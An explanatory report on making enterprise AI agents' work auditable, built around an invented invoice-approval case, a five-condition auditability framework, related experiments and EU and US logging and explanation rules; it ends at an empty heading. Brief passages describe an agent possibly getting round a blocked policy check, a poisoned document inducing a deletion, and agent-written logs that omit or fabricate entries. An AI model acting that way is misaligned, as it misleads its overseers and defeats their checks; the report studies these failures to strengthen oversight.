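# Grounding LLM Agents in Structured Business Knowledge So That Their Work Can Be Audited

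## Enterprise agents, structured business knowledge and an example to follow

An enterprise agent is a language model that works on a company's own affairs, such as its invoices, customer accounts and sales database, by planning steps and calling software tools to carry them out. Grounding such an agent in structured business knowledge means tying each term, fact and step it uses to an item in a maintained business source that someone can look up, such as a row in the order ledger or a numbered clause of the purchasing policy. Companies do this partly for accuracy and partly so that people can audit the work afterwards. For the work to be auditable, the preserved record must be enough to establish what happened, whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible.

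Accounts payable, the office that pays a company's suppliers, is a representative example of where enterprise agents work. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists accounts payable agents that extract data from PDF invoices, look for duplicates, check invoices against purchase orders, contracts and business rules, and make the payments.

### From request to action

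A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that gives it a task, standing instructions and a list of tools with descriptions. The model writes a plan, or just a first step, and then a tool call, which is a request to another program, such as a database query or a payment order. The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next call, and so on until it gives an answer or takes the action that ends the task.

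*Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, 2026), an article by two technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, illustrates this with a hypothetical case. An employee reports trouble with a purchase order, a company's written commitment to buy something at a stated price. The agent retrieves a troubleshooting guide, queries a live system to see whether the payment service is down, and opens a help-desk ticket. The first two calls only read data, but the third changes something, and some changes are harder to undo than others. A ticket is easy to close, while a payment to an outside account may be impossible to recover.

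A clerk doing the same job knows a good deal that nobody wrote down. An analyst knows that the company's revenue figure excludes returns and that the fiscal year starts in February, but an agent has to get both facts from somewhere. In another of Sadalage and Chandrasekaran's examples, a product's price rose last week from $49.99 to $59.99, but the agent's data source has not refreshed. A sales rep might have remembered the change. The agent follows its workflow perfectly but quotes the old price, and the company loses $10 on each unit sold.

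### How a company writes down what it knows

A *schema* is a formal statement of which kinds of record exist, which fields they have and which values each field may hold. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran give one for a table of prices: every row needs a product identifier, the price must be above zero, and the currency must be dollars, euros or pounds. These rules catch a negative price but not a plausible price that is out of date, so they separately require the data to be no more than 24 hours old.

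An *ontology* is a formal model of a business's concepts, the relations between them and the rules they obey. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "event" as an example. The Olympics count as an event under an ontology that allows an event to have several venues and starting times, but not under one that requires exactly one of each. Neither definition is wrong, but the people sharing the data have to agree on one.

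A *knowledge graph* stores facts as typed things joined by typed links, often following an ontology. "Santiago is the capital of Chile" is one link between two things, and if the ontology includes the rule that all capitals are cities, software can derive that Santiago is a city. In a purchasing department, links might connect an invoice to its order, the order to the employee who requested it, and that employee to a manager who can approve the payment.

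A *semantic layer* is a set of shared definitions of business terms and measures that sits between the raw tables and whoever queries them. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) give the example of a data team that defines "revenue" as the sales amount from the online-sales table, excluding cancelled orders. (Both work at Cube, which sells semantic-layer software.) They distinguish two forms of semantic layer. In one, software compiles a request for revenue into a database query by fixed rules. In the other, the team puts a document of written definitions in the model's prompt, and the model has to apply them correctly.

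*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, works mostly on documents. Software searches a collection for passages that look relevant to a question and gives them to the model as context for its answer. If a user asks how far an invoice may exceed its order, the search will probably return the right paragraph of the purchasing policy, but that paragraph may come from an outdated version. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran describe a company that updates a policy but fails to rebuild the search index, so the agent retrieves the old version and confidently answers from it.

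*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), a system for answering questions over company databases, combines several of these pieces in one run. It first turns the user's question into a structured statement of what the user wants. Software then assembles the approved definitions and the limits on what this user may see, and the model writes a query from them. A checker tests the query against the schema, the definitions and the access limits. If the query fails, the checker returns it with a list of faults, and the model can revise it up to three times. The user receives the answer along with the query, definitions and filters used to produce it.

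A *trace* is the logged sequence of steps, inputs and outputs from one run of an agent. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran sketch one for a bank's agent that handles letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay a seller. The agent retrieved the customer's identity checks (verified), queried the sanctions list (clear), compared the credit terms with the bank's policy (within limits) and approved.

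### An invented invoice

The following case is invented, including the company, its policy and all the figures. An employee asks an agent whether to release a supplier's invoice for payment. The invoice is for €48,000 net, or €57,600 with 20% tax. The purchase order is for €45,000 net, so the supplier has billed €3,000, or about 6.7%, more than the order amount.

Version 7 of the purchasing policy is in force. It contains two business constraints, which are organisational rules that limit what an agent or employee may conclude or do. An invoice may exceed its order by at most 5%, and someone other than the requester must approve any payment above €25,000. The company's files also hold version 6, which version 7 replaced, and version 8, an unadopted draft.

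| Policy version | Status | Permitted overrun | Ceiling on a €45,000 order | Result for €48,000 net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | superseded | 10% | €49,500 | within the ceiling |
| 7 | in force | 5% | €47,250 | hold |
| 8 | draft | 3% | €46,350 | hold |

The ceiling is the order amount multiplied by one plus the permitted overrun, so under version 7 it is 45,000 × 1.05 = €47,250. The invoice is €750 above that, so the correct answer is "hold". A second person's approval would not change this, because a payment has to satisfy both rules. The approval rule applies to the payment with or without tax, since both amounts are well over €25,000.

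Real organisations use similar rules. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation*, part of the documentation for its business software, gives an example with a 5% tolerance, in which the software flags an invoice above 105.00 for an order total of 100.00. Under Harvard's *Hold for Match & Match Exception*, a price difference of $10 or more on items from outside the university's catalogue puts the invoice on hold. A Harvard approver can override the hold, but the invented policy has no override, which keeps the right answer beyond dispute. The invented policy's second rule is a common safeguard against fraud and error. The US government's *2-10. Separation of Duties* applies it to purchase cards by barring any one person from handling an entire transaction.

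Now suppose the agent works from version 6 because the search index is stale. It computes a ceiling of €49,500, finds the invoice below it and clears the overrun. If a second employee has signed, the invoice is paid. The arithmetic is correct and every tool call has succeeded, but version 6 was not the governing record, which is the policy, contract or delegation that is in force and applies to the case.

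Or suppose the agent uses the draft, perhaps because it is the newest file in the folder. The ceiling is then €46,350, so the agent holds the invoice. This is the correct decision, but the agent reached it using the wrong document. If the invoice against the same order were for €47,000, version 7 would permit it but the draft would block it, and the supplier would be left waiting for money that the company has no reason to withhold.

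An agent can also reach the right decision by accident if it mishandles tax. If it compares the invoice with tax (€57,600) to the order without tax (€45,000), it finds an overrun of 28% and holds the invoice under any of the three versions. It would also hold an invoice that matched its order exactly, because the tax alone would look like a 20% overrun.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) works through a synthetic example that goes wrong in the same way as the version 6 run. A clerk asks an agent to validate a $45,000 invoice for consulting. The agent reads a payment procedure from January 2024, under which invoices below $50,000 need only the standard checks. The company had lowered that limit to $25,000 in October, but nobody had updated the procedure. The agent looks up the vendor, the order, the contract and the budget. Every lookup succeeds, but the vendor's row is flagged for procurement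 review and the order's row shows procurement approval as still pending. The old procedure has no step for checking either field, so the agent passes over both and reports that the invoice is in order. Internal audit catches the payment later. The researchers, who work at Amazon, wrote the example to demonstrate their debugging tool, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen, but each step in it is ordinary.

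A test that counts only correct answers would catch the version 6 run but miss the one that relied on the draft. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests agents built by language models, includes a task with 60 supplier invoices, and its scoring covers more than the verdict. The decision to flag or not carries 30% of the score, and the share of faulty invoices caught carries another 30%. The remaining 40% is split evenly between naming the type of discrepancy and giving a reason specific enough for a reviewer to act on, with amounts and line references. An agent relying on draft version 8 could still get full marks, because it would flag the invoice, classify it as an overrun and cite the €3,000.

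### Six months later

In Sadalage and Chandrasekaran's banking example, the agent approves a $2.4 million transaction in about 30 seconds, and six months later a regulator wants to know why. The invoice raises the same question on a smaller scale, namely what a reviewer would need six months later to tell these runs apart.

Suppose the company recorded only the invoice number, the amount, the time and the decision, such as "hold". The runs on version 7 and on the draft would then leave identical entries. The run on version 6 would leave a different one, "release", but the reviewer could not tell whether the agent used an old policy, made an arithmetic error or never consulted a policy. Recording that the agent read the purchasing policy would help little unless the entry also included the version. The reviewer could not rely on the current policy either, because the company may have adopted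 version 8 since the run. A €47,000 invoice that the company properly paid under version 7 would look like a breach under version 8.

A full trace helps, but finding the fault in one takes work. Zhao and colleagues gave their tool the whole trace and the user's complaint for each of 60 synthetic failures, and it identified the step where the error began in 72.7% of them. On ten longer traces of 14 or 15 steps, its success rate was 40%. The tool also needs some sign of dissatisfaction to start from, and a company has little reason to complain about an invoice that the agent correctly held.

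Regulated firms have a direct interest in being able to audit agents' work. FINRA oversees US brokerage firms, and the *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 oversight report lists among the risks of agents that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace or explain. Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, repeats the point in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* and adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision relies on.

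Even when the policy version is certain, a reviewer can be unable to check whether the approval rule was followed. Many programs act through a shared service account, a login that belongs to software rather than to a particular person, and Sadalage and Chandrasekaran point out that a regulator can learn almost nothing from such a name in a log. If the payment record shows only that the service account entered the approval, the reviewer cannot establish that the requester and the approver were two different people.

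## Auditability: what a record must contain to support a verdict

A reviewer who finds only a service account in the approval field cannot tell whether the company followed its approval rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly by researchers at the University of Southern California, makes this inconclusive outcome central to its definition of auditability. The paper separates three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is that someone can determine whether the system complied with its rules and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against the rules and establishing who was responsible, which even an excellent auditor cannot do without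 that evidence.

### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues work backwards from what a finished audit should deliver. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under review, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding (comply or violate) under a stated rule, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the record's protection against alteration. If the agent releases the €48,000 invoice on version 6, s is the payment, and c includes the search that returned the old policy and the second employee's signature. The finding ν is "violate", because version 7 caps the overrun at 5%. The chain r runs from the payment service back through the agent to the employee who made the request. Defined this way, the chain would probably miss whoever let the search index go stale, although the company may care most about that person.

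Each part of the verdict has a matching condition, and each condition has its own measures. Suppose an agent is handling the €47,000 invoice, which version 7 of the policy permits. It reads the invoice, the order and the policy, then tries to pay, but the payment system rejects the attempt because nobody has approved the payment. The agent obtains an approval and pays. These six steps fall into four phases: lookup, rejected attempt, approval and payment. The log omits the rejected attempt, its policy entry lacks the version, and its approval entry names only a service account.

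| Condition | Reviewer's question | Main measures | Result for this log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | share of relevant actions in the record; average share of the needed fields that survive for those actions | 5 of 6; 90%, if each entry needs four fields |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | share of phases in the record; amount of activity in the missing phases | 3 of 4; one step |
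| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | share of rules that the record can settle | 1 of 3 |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | share of actions with a complete chain back to the originator | 4 of 6 |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | a scale from 0 to 3 | 0, for an ordinary database table |

The three rules here are the 5% limit, approval by a second person, and a standing instruction for the agent to work from the version in force. An auditor can use the log to determine compliance with only the 5% limit, and only if the company also keeps a dated register of the policies it has adopted.

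The two measures of action recoverability, coverage and fidelity, detect different faults. A log that records every database call but omits the queries and the returned data scores 100% on coverage but close to zero on fidelity, the share of needed fields that the log keeps.

Lifecycle coverage means recording retries, fallbacks and approvals, which ordinary traces often omit. In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves. If the log contains only the final email, a reviewer cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the check, and the same problem arises with the rejected payment.

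Auditors often can't determine who was responsible when agents delegate tasks. For example, agent A may hand a task to agent B, which picks a third-party tool that calls an outside service. The log may then contain B's call but nothing about A or the choice of tool.

At level 0 of the integrity scale, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. Level 1 is an append-only log, from which nobody can delete entries. At level 2, each entry carries a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change breaks the chain. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log. The other four conditions depend on integrity, because even a complete record is of little use if someone could have rewritten it.

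Formally, a run is auditable when its main measures reach thresholds the company sets for that deployment and the amount of missing lifecycle activity stays under a ceiling. Three further measures describe how hard the audit is but do not affect whether the run qualifies: the delay before a violation becomes detectable, the average length of the recovered responsibility chains, and the time needed to verify the log's integrity.

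Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing thresholds, and averages can mislead. The log in the table scores 83% on coverage and 90% on fidelity, but a reviewer can use it to decide only one rule in three. If a company has 20 rules and a 95% threshold, a record could pass without establishing who approved a payment. Nian and colleagues' definition of accountability is stricter because it requires that the reviewer be able to decide every relevant rule.

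### When a rule is undecidable from the record

For Nian and colleagues, checking a rule against a record can have three outcomes: comply, violate and ⊥, which means undecidable from the record. Their Proposition 1 gives a condition that guarantees ⊥. Take a rule π and an audit record L. Let F be the set of fields the rule requires, S the set of steps whose entries could help decide it, and R(s) the set of fields about step s that a reviewer can recover from L. Provided S is not empty:

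if some f ∈ F satisfies f ∉ R(s) for every s ∈ S, then π(L) = ⊥.

If a required field is missing from every relevant step, nobody can tell from the record whether the rule was followed, however many events the log contains.

For example, to check the instruction to work from the version in force, a reviewer needs to know which version the agent used and which was in force that day. Without the version field, the version 7 and draft runs on the €48,000 invoice again leave identical logs. Only the run on version 7 followed the instruction, but anyone working only from the logs has to give both runs the same verdict, so either "comply" or "violate" would be wrong about one of them. Logging the response time of every tool call and the details of ten thousand other invoices would not help the reviewer.

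The argument fails if something else in the record reveals which version the agent used. If the logs had included the ceiling the agent computed, a reviewer could infer version 7 from €47,250 and the draft from €46,350. The argument also fails if the reviewer doesn't need the missing field to check the rule in question. A reviewer can check the 5% limit without knowing which version the agent used, because that check uses the version in force, which the dated register supplies.

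Nian and colleagues give a shorter proof. They count a rule as decidable only when the record contains every required field, so a missing field makes it undecidable by definition. The argument from two identical logs follows a lemma in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers. According to the lemma, no reliable procedure can give a definite verdict when the same records fit one history in which a claim holds and another in which it fails.

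Proposition 1 can be too strong if read literally. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) handles incomplete logs by marking each elementary condition true, false or unknown. Suppose the company combines the 5% limit and the approval requirement into one rule, and the agent releases the €48,000 invoice. The approver's name is missing, but the overrun alone breaks the combined rule, so the verdict is "violate". For the €47,000 invoice, the overrun is within the limit, but the approval condition remains unknown. The paper's algorithm checks what it can against the current log and returns the remaining conditions as a "residual policy" to check when more evidence arrives. Proposition 1 therefore holds only if a "required" field is one that the rule needs whatever the other fields contain.

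Garg and colleagues applied their method to the 84 clauses of the US medical privacy rule that govern the transmission of information. They estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in 24 more. Other conditions, such as whether a hospital believes that a patient's death was suspicious, need human input. Nian and colleagues leave such questions out by restricting their framework to structural rules, which a machine can check. One such rule is "Someone other than the requester must approve." The restriction excludes "the agent should not disclose anything that could identify the customer", and a fuller log would not make that rule structural.

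### How auditability differs from related properties

*Observability* is how much operators can see of a running system through its logs, traces and dashboards. Much of an audit record comes from the same instruments, so observability is easily confused with auditability. *LEDGER* (2026), a paper on a tool for reviewing agent sessions, says that visibility is "not the same as auditability" because a trace can contain every event without indicating which ones matter for checking a particular conclusion. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another difference with an agent that deletes a file, either because the user asked it to or because it retrieved a poisoned document that induced the deletion. The system log shows the deletion in both cases, but not whether anyone authorised it.

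*Monitoring* means watching for trouble while the agent runs, usually with automatic detectors. Suppose a monitor alerts whenever the company pays an invoice above its ceiling, and stores only those alerts. Even if the monitor works perfectly, its alerts won't help the company explain to a supplier why the agent held a €47,000 invoice. Detectors can also mislead about the runs they do cover. In controlled tests on synthetic arithmetic and chemistry tasks, *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that some detector outputs were correct under the detectors' own rules but incomplete or misleading as descriptions of the trace.

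*Explainability* is the ability to give an understandable reason for a result. "The invoice exceeds its order by €3,000" is an understandable and true reason for holding the €48,000 invoice, but the agent could give it whether it had used version 7 of the policy or the draft. An agent's stated reason may also differ from what drove its decision. A log with the amounts, the policy version and the approver's name can show whether the work met all three of the company's rules, even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at its words.

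*Reproducibility* is the ability to run the process again and get the same result. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points out that many logging systems store enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate. If an engineer restores the model, the stale index and the invoice and runs the agent again, it may well release the €48,000 a second time, but the reviewer still won't know whether version 6 was in force. If the model gives a different answer on the second run, the reviewer can still establish what happened in the first run from a good record of it.

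*Correctness* is independent of auditability. An agent that releases the €48,000 invoice on version 6 and logs the version, the amounts and both employees' names has made a wrong decision that is fully auditable. If it holds the invoice on version 7 and logs only "hold", the decision is right, but nobody can check how the agent reached it. Solozobov uses this separation to measure record quality in fields such as fraud detection, where a company may not learn for months, or ever, whether a decision was right.

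### What the experiments measured

Nian and colleagues group auditability methods by when they act. Before deployment, engineers can inspect code and settings but not behaviour. During a run, software can intercept and log each action. Afterwards, a reviewer has only the surviving evidence and cannot recover a field that left no trace. The paper offers evidence for each stage, all from tools that members of the same group built. The researchers have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and they examined no commercial systems.

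The evidence for the stage before deployment comes from *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), which introduced a scanner that analyses agents' source code and configuration without running them. Its scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it.

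Nian and colleagues treat these findings as a lower bound on the problem, reasoning that code without basic security checks is unlikely to meet the heavier demands of an audit. The inference is plausible but loose, because a tool that dangerously passes unchecked text to a database may still log every query in full. Some of the findings may also be false alarms. When the group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the program, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw grants to its plugins on purpose. The proportion may differ for the other six projects, but only 134 of their 617 findings reached the scanner's highest confidence tier. The scan shows that public agent code often lacks basic safeguards, but it doesn't measure how many agents keep an inadequate record.

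*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) tests whether every action can be checked during a run without slowing the agent too much. It describes a gateway that intercepts each tool call before it runs, scans it for signs of attack and checks it against the company's rules. The gateway then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes each decision to a signed, hash-chained log. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the gateway added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. On the researchers' own test sets, the gateway blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. Those 6 were all legitimate database queries with an "or" condition.

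This is good evidence that automatic checks need not slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues present the 8.3 milliseconds as the time needed for checking with tamper-evident records, but Yuan and colleagues list only extracting the call, the network round trip, classification and rule evaluation as parts of the measurement, not signing and chaining the log entries. The figure also leaves out the wait for a human reviewer, which can last up to five minutes before the request times out. In the invented company, every payment above €25,000 needs a person's approval, so that wait would matter far more than the time the automatic checks take.

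Nian and colleagues also fill in an "Auditability Card" for the gateway. This disclosure form has one question for each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. The gateway records each call's arguments, output, time and policy decision, and reaches the top integrity level. However, it captures only part of the delegation chain behind a call, has no built-in way to recover missing logs, and misses any call an agent makes outside the software the gateway instruments.

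The third body of evidence concerns runs whose logs are gone. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reviewer can still tell which agent wrote which part of a shared text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly biases its choice of words. A reviewer who holds the keys scores each one against a sliding window of text and marks the points where the best match changes. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent.

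A harder test used transcripts of failed runs and asked which agent had caused the failure. With the agents' names intact, accuracy was between 33% and 54%, depending on the procedure. With the names removed, accuracy for the same procedures was between 0% and about 4% without the hidden signals, and between 21.5% and 24.5% with them. Even with the signals, a reviewer would still blame the wrong agent more than three times in four.

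The method works only if every agent embedded the signal beforehand, and the evaluation did not include attempts to remove or forge it. It recovers only authorship, so for the invoice it could not supply the policy version or the approver's name, which a verdict also needs. A payment order contains little besides an amount and an account number, so it would probably have too few words to carry a signal.

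### Whether five conditions are enough

Nian and colleagues argue that a defensible verdict needs all five of these conditions because each can fail while the others hold. For instance, a log that anyone can edit might still seem to satisfy the first four. They also argue that no further condition is needed, since any other candidate either reduces to one of the five or limits how a company may collect evidence. For example, they place timeliness under policy checkability, as the delay before a violation comes to light, and treat privacy as a design limit. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

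The number depends partly on how one divides the subject. Solozobov uses three properties: a reviewer must be able to reconstruct the decision and evaluate it, and the evidence must date from when the decision was made. That last requirement has no separate heading among the five. Nian and colleagues come close to it when they note that signing a log later cannot prove that nobody changed it before then.

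Readability for a human reviewer is a more serious candidate. Nian and colleagues reply that record fidelity largely captures it, but fidelity is only a count of fields, and a log can contain every needed field and still be too hard to follow. In three user studies described in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that basic action traces were cumbersome for people verifying an agent's work. An interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. Logs can be hard to review because of how they are organized, as well as how long they are. According to *Atlas* (2026), researchers reviewing agents' runs made their own matrices and dependency graphs because they could not readily answer their questions from a chronological log.

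Readability is therefore distinct from fidelity, but the better reason to leave it off the list is that a log can support a verdict without being readable. A program can check a structural rule against a log that no person could follow. Someone can also sort, filter or chart an unwieldy log years later, but they can't extract an approver's name that it never contained. Readability, like verification time, is thus a measure of how hard an audit is. It matters more when a rule needs human judgement, such as whether a consultant's fee was reasonable, because a person who misreads the log can reach a wrong verdict even when every field is present.

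A bigger gap in the framework concerns who writes the record. Nian and colleagues define coverage as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. A researcher running a test knows how many actions there were, but a reviewer six months later does not. Suppose the agent's signed log lists 12 payments for March, and every signature is valid. If the bank statement lists 13 payments from the agent's account, the log may be incomplete, because valid signatures cannot reveal an entry that was never written. Yue Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case in which a signed log listed three emails but the mail server recorded four. They also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

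It can be much harder for a company to support a claim about its agent than for a critic to refute it. Suppose the company claims that a second person approved every payment above €25,000 in March. A critic can refute this by finding one such payment with no matching entry in a complete approval log kept by another system. To support the claim, a reviewer needs evidence that no payment is missing from the record. Yue Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's own log can never provide this evidence if the agent was able to omit a payment, because the log would look the same whether or not it had done so.

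Approvals raise the same problem. If the only evidence of an approval is a click that the agent's own chat window logged, the reviewer is again relying on the agent's software. Yue Zhao and colleagues propose that a separate system record the approval together with the details it covers, so that nobody can use an approval for €45,000 to justify a payment of €48,000.

Yue Zhao and colleagues present these requirements as refinements of the five conditions. The requirements do fit under those headings, but they change what a company has to build. Even if the agent's log is detailed and has the highest integrity rating, the company also needs a separate record that the agent does not write, such as the bank's statement or the payment system's records.

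## What laws and supervisors ask of the record

How much of this a company must do by law depends mostly on what the agent decides and about whom. A bank that uses an agent to refuse consumers' loan applications must give the applicants reasons and, in the EU, will soon have to keep logs. A company that uses the same model to hold a supplier's invoice has to follow little beyond ordinary bookkeeping and tax law. Much of what US bank supervisors have published about AI is guidance, which examiners may ask about but cannot enforce.

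### The EU AI Act's logging rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring, remote biometric identification and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers is not on the list. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the *deployer*, which uses it in its own business. A bank that builds and uses its own credit agent is both provider and deployer.

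*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These are events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor it in use. For most systems the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a credit agent's log could satisfy it without naming the policy version or the employee who signed.

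The law sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The invoice log lacked close equivalents of two of these items, the policy version (similar to the reference database) and the approver's name (similar to the verifier's identity).

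Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Deployers have the same minimum (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a deployer that rents an agent as an online service may hold very few. If a regulator asks about a transaction six months later, as in the letter-of-credit example, a company that kept to the minimum could have just deleted the log. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, which may mean a longer period. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

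None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and the designation of national authorities were late. According to Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026. Once finished, the standards may supply the list of fields that Article 12 lacks.

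Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the start date is exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Vendors replace an agent's underlying model every few months, and companies rewrite its instructions even more often. If a new model counts as a significant design change, agents won't stay exempt for long.

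### Reasons owed to the person affected

The EU duties already in force mostly concern explanations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know why.

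The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

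A full trace is therefore the wrong thing to send to the customer, although the company may need one to write the explanation. If the agent applied an old credit policy, the company can't just describe its current one, because the Court asked for the principles "actually" applied. Describing the effect of different data can also be difficult. Anyone can calculate from a fixed rule that €200 more in monthly income would have changed the decision, but if a language model made the decision, the company would have to run the case again with altered figures, probably several times because the answers vary. Six months later, it can do that only if it still has the same model, instructions and data.

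These rules can apply to a decision even if a human signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by giving people adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that this right also covers decisions with a human in the loop.

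It is doubtful whether anyone can use that right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which do not contain the right. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems is in the postponed sections. The exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act, so it limits this right as well as the logging rules. On a literal reading, the right is in force but will apply to almost nothing before December 2027.

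In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months. A 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says that using a complex model doesn't excuse vague reasons. *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a compliance guide, treats the circular as still current in April 2026. The circular is guidance, but the regulation is binding.

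### What US bank examiners can ask for

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 document that had been the main US guidance on banks' quantitative models. The replacement, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes deterministic rule-based software. If a bank used a language model to read invoices and a fixed program to enforce the 5% limit, both parts of the process would fall outside the guidance. Even where the guidance does apply, supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

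OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issued on 4 November 2026, gives examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. (The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.) The framework's sixteen components fall into six groups. "Documentation & Auditability" is in the Assurance group, which concerns evidence that the controls on an agent continue to work. The OCC also advises examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By that measure, an agent that releases payments deserves close attention even if its technology is basic.

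The OCC's framework places no duties on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves by it. The wording is also permissive. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a bank "may" document which data and systems an agent can access and what actions it can take. The bank's data governance "may" address lineage and retention, including for the new data in prompts, outputs and logs.

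The OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination but do not mandate specific practices, according to Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. But federal regulators have also made it harder to criticise a bank for poor records alone. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. If a bank has sparse logs but no losses, examiners may say little about the logs until something goes wrong.

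An opinion article in American Banker suggests asking bank executives whether they could name, without first making a phone call, the individual accountable for the performance of each agent running in a critical process. That question would test responsibility better than a general statement that a committee oversees AI, but no US banking rule described here requires an answer.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, which creates no new legal requirements either, is more specific about logs. It suggests that brokerage firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and consider how to follow an agent's actions and decisions. Canada's banking supervisor has chosen a wider scope than the US agencies. In Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, it counts AI and machine-learning methods as models and expects institutions to inventory and document them. Those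 records would help a reviewer find out which model a bank was running on a given date, but the reviewer would still need a separate record of why the bank approved a particular transaction.

### Older rules with exact fields

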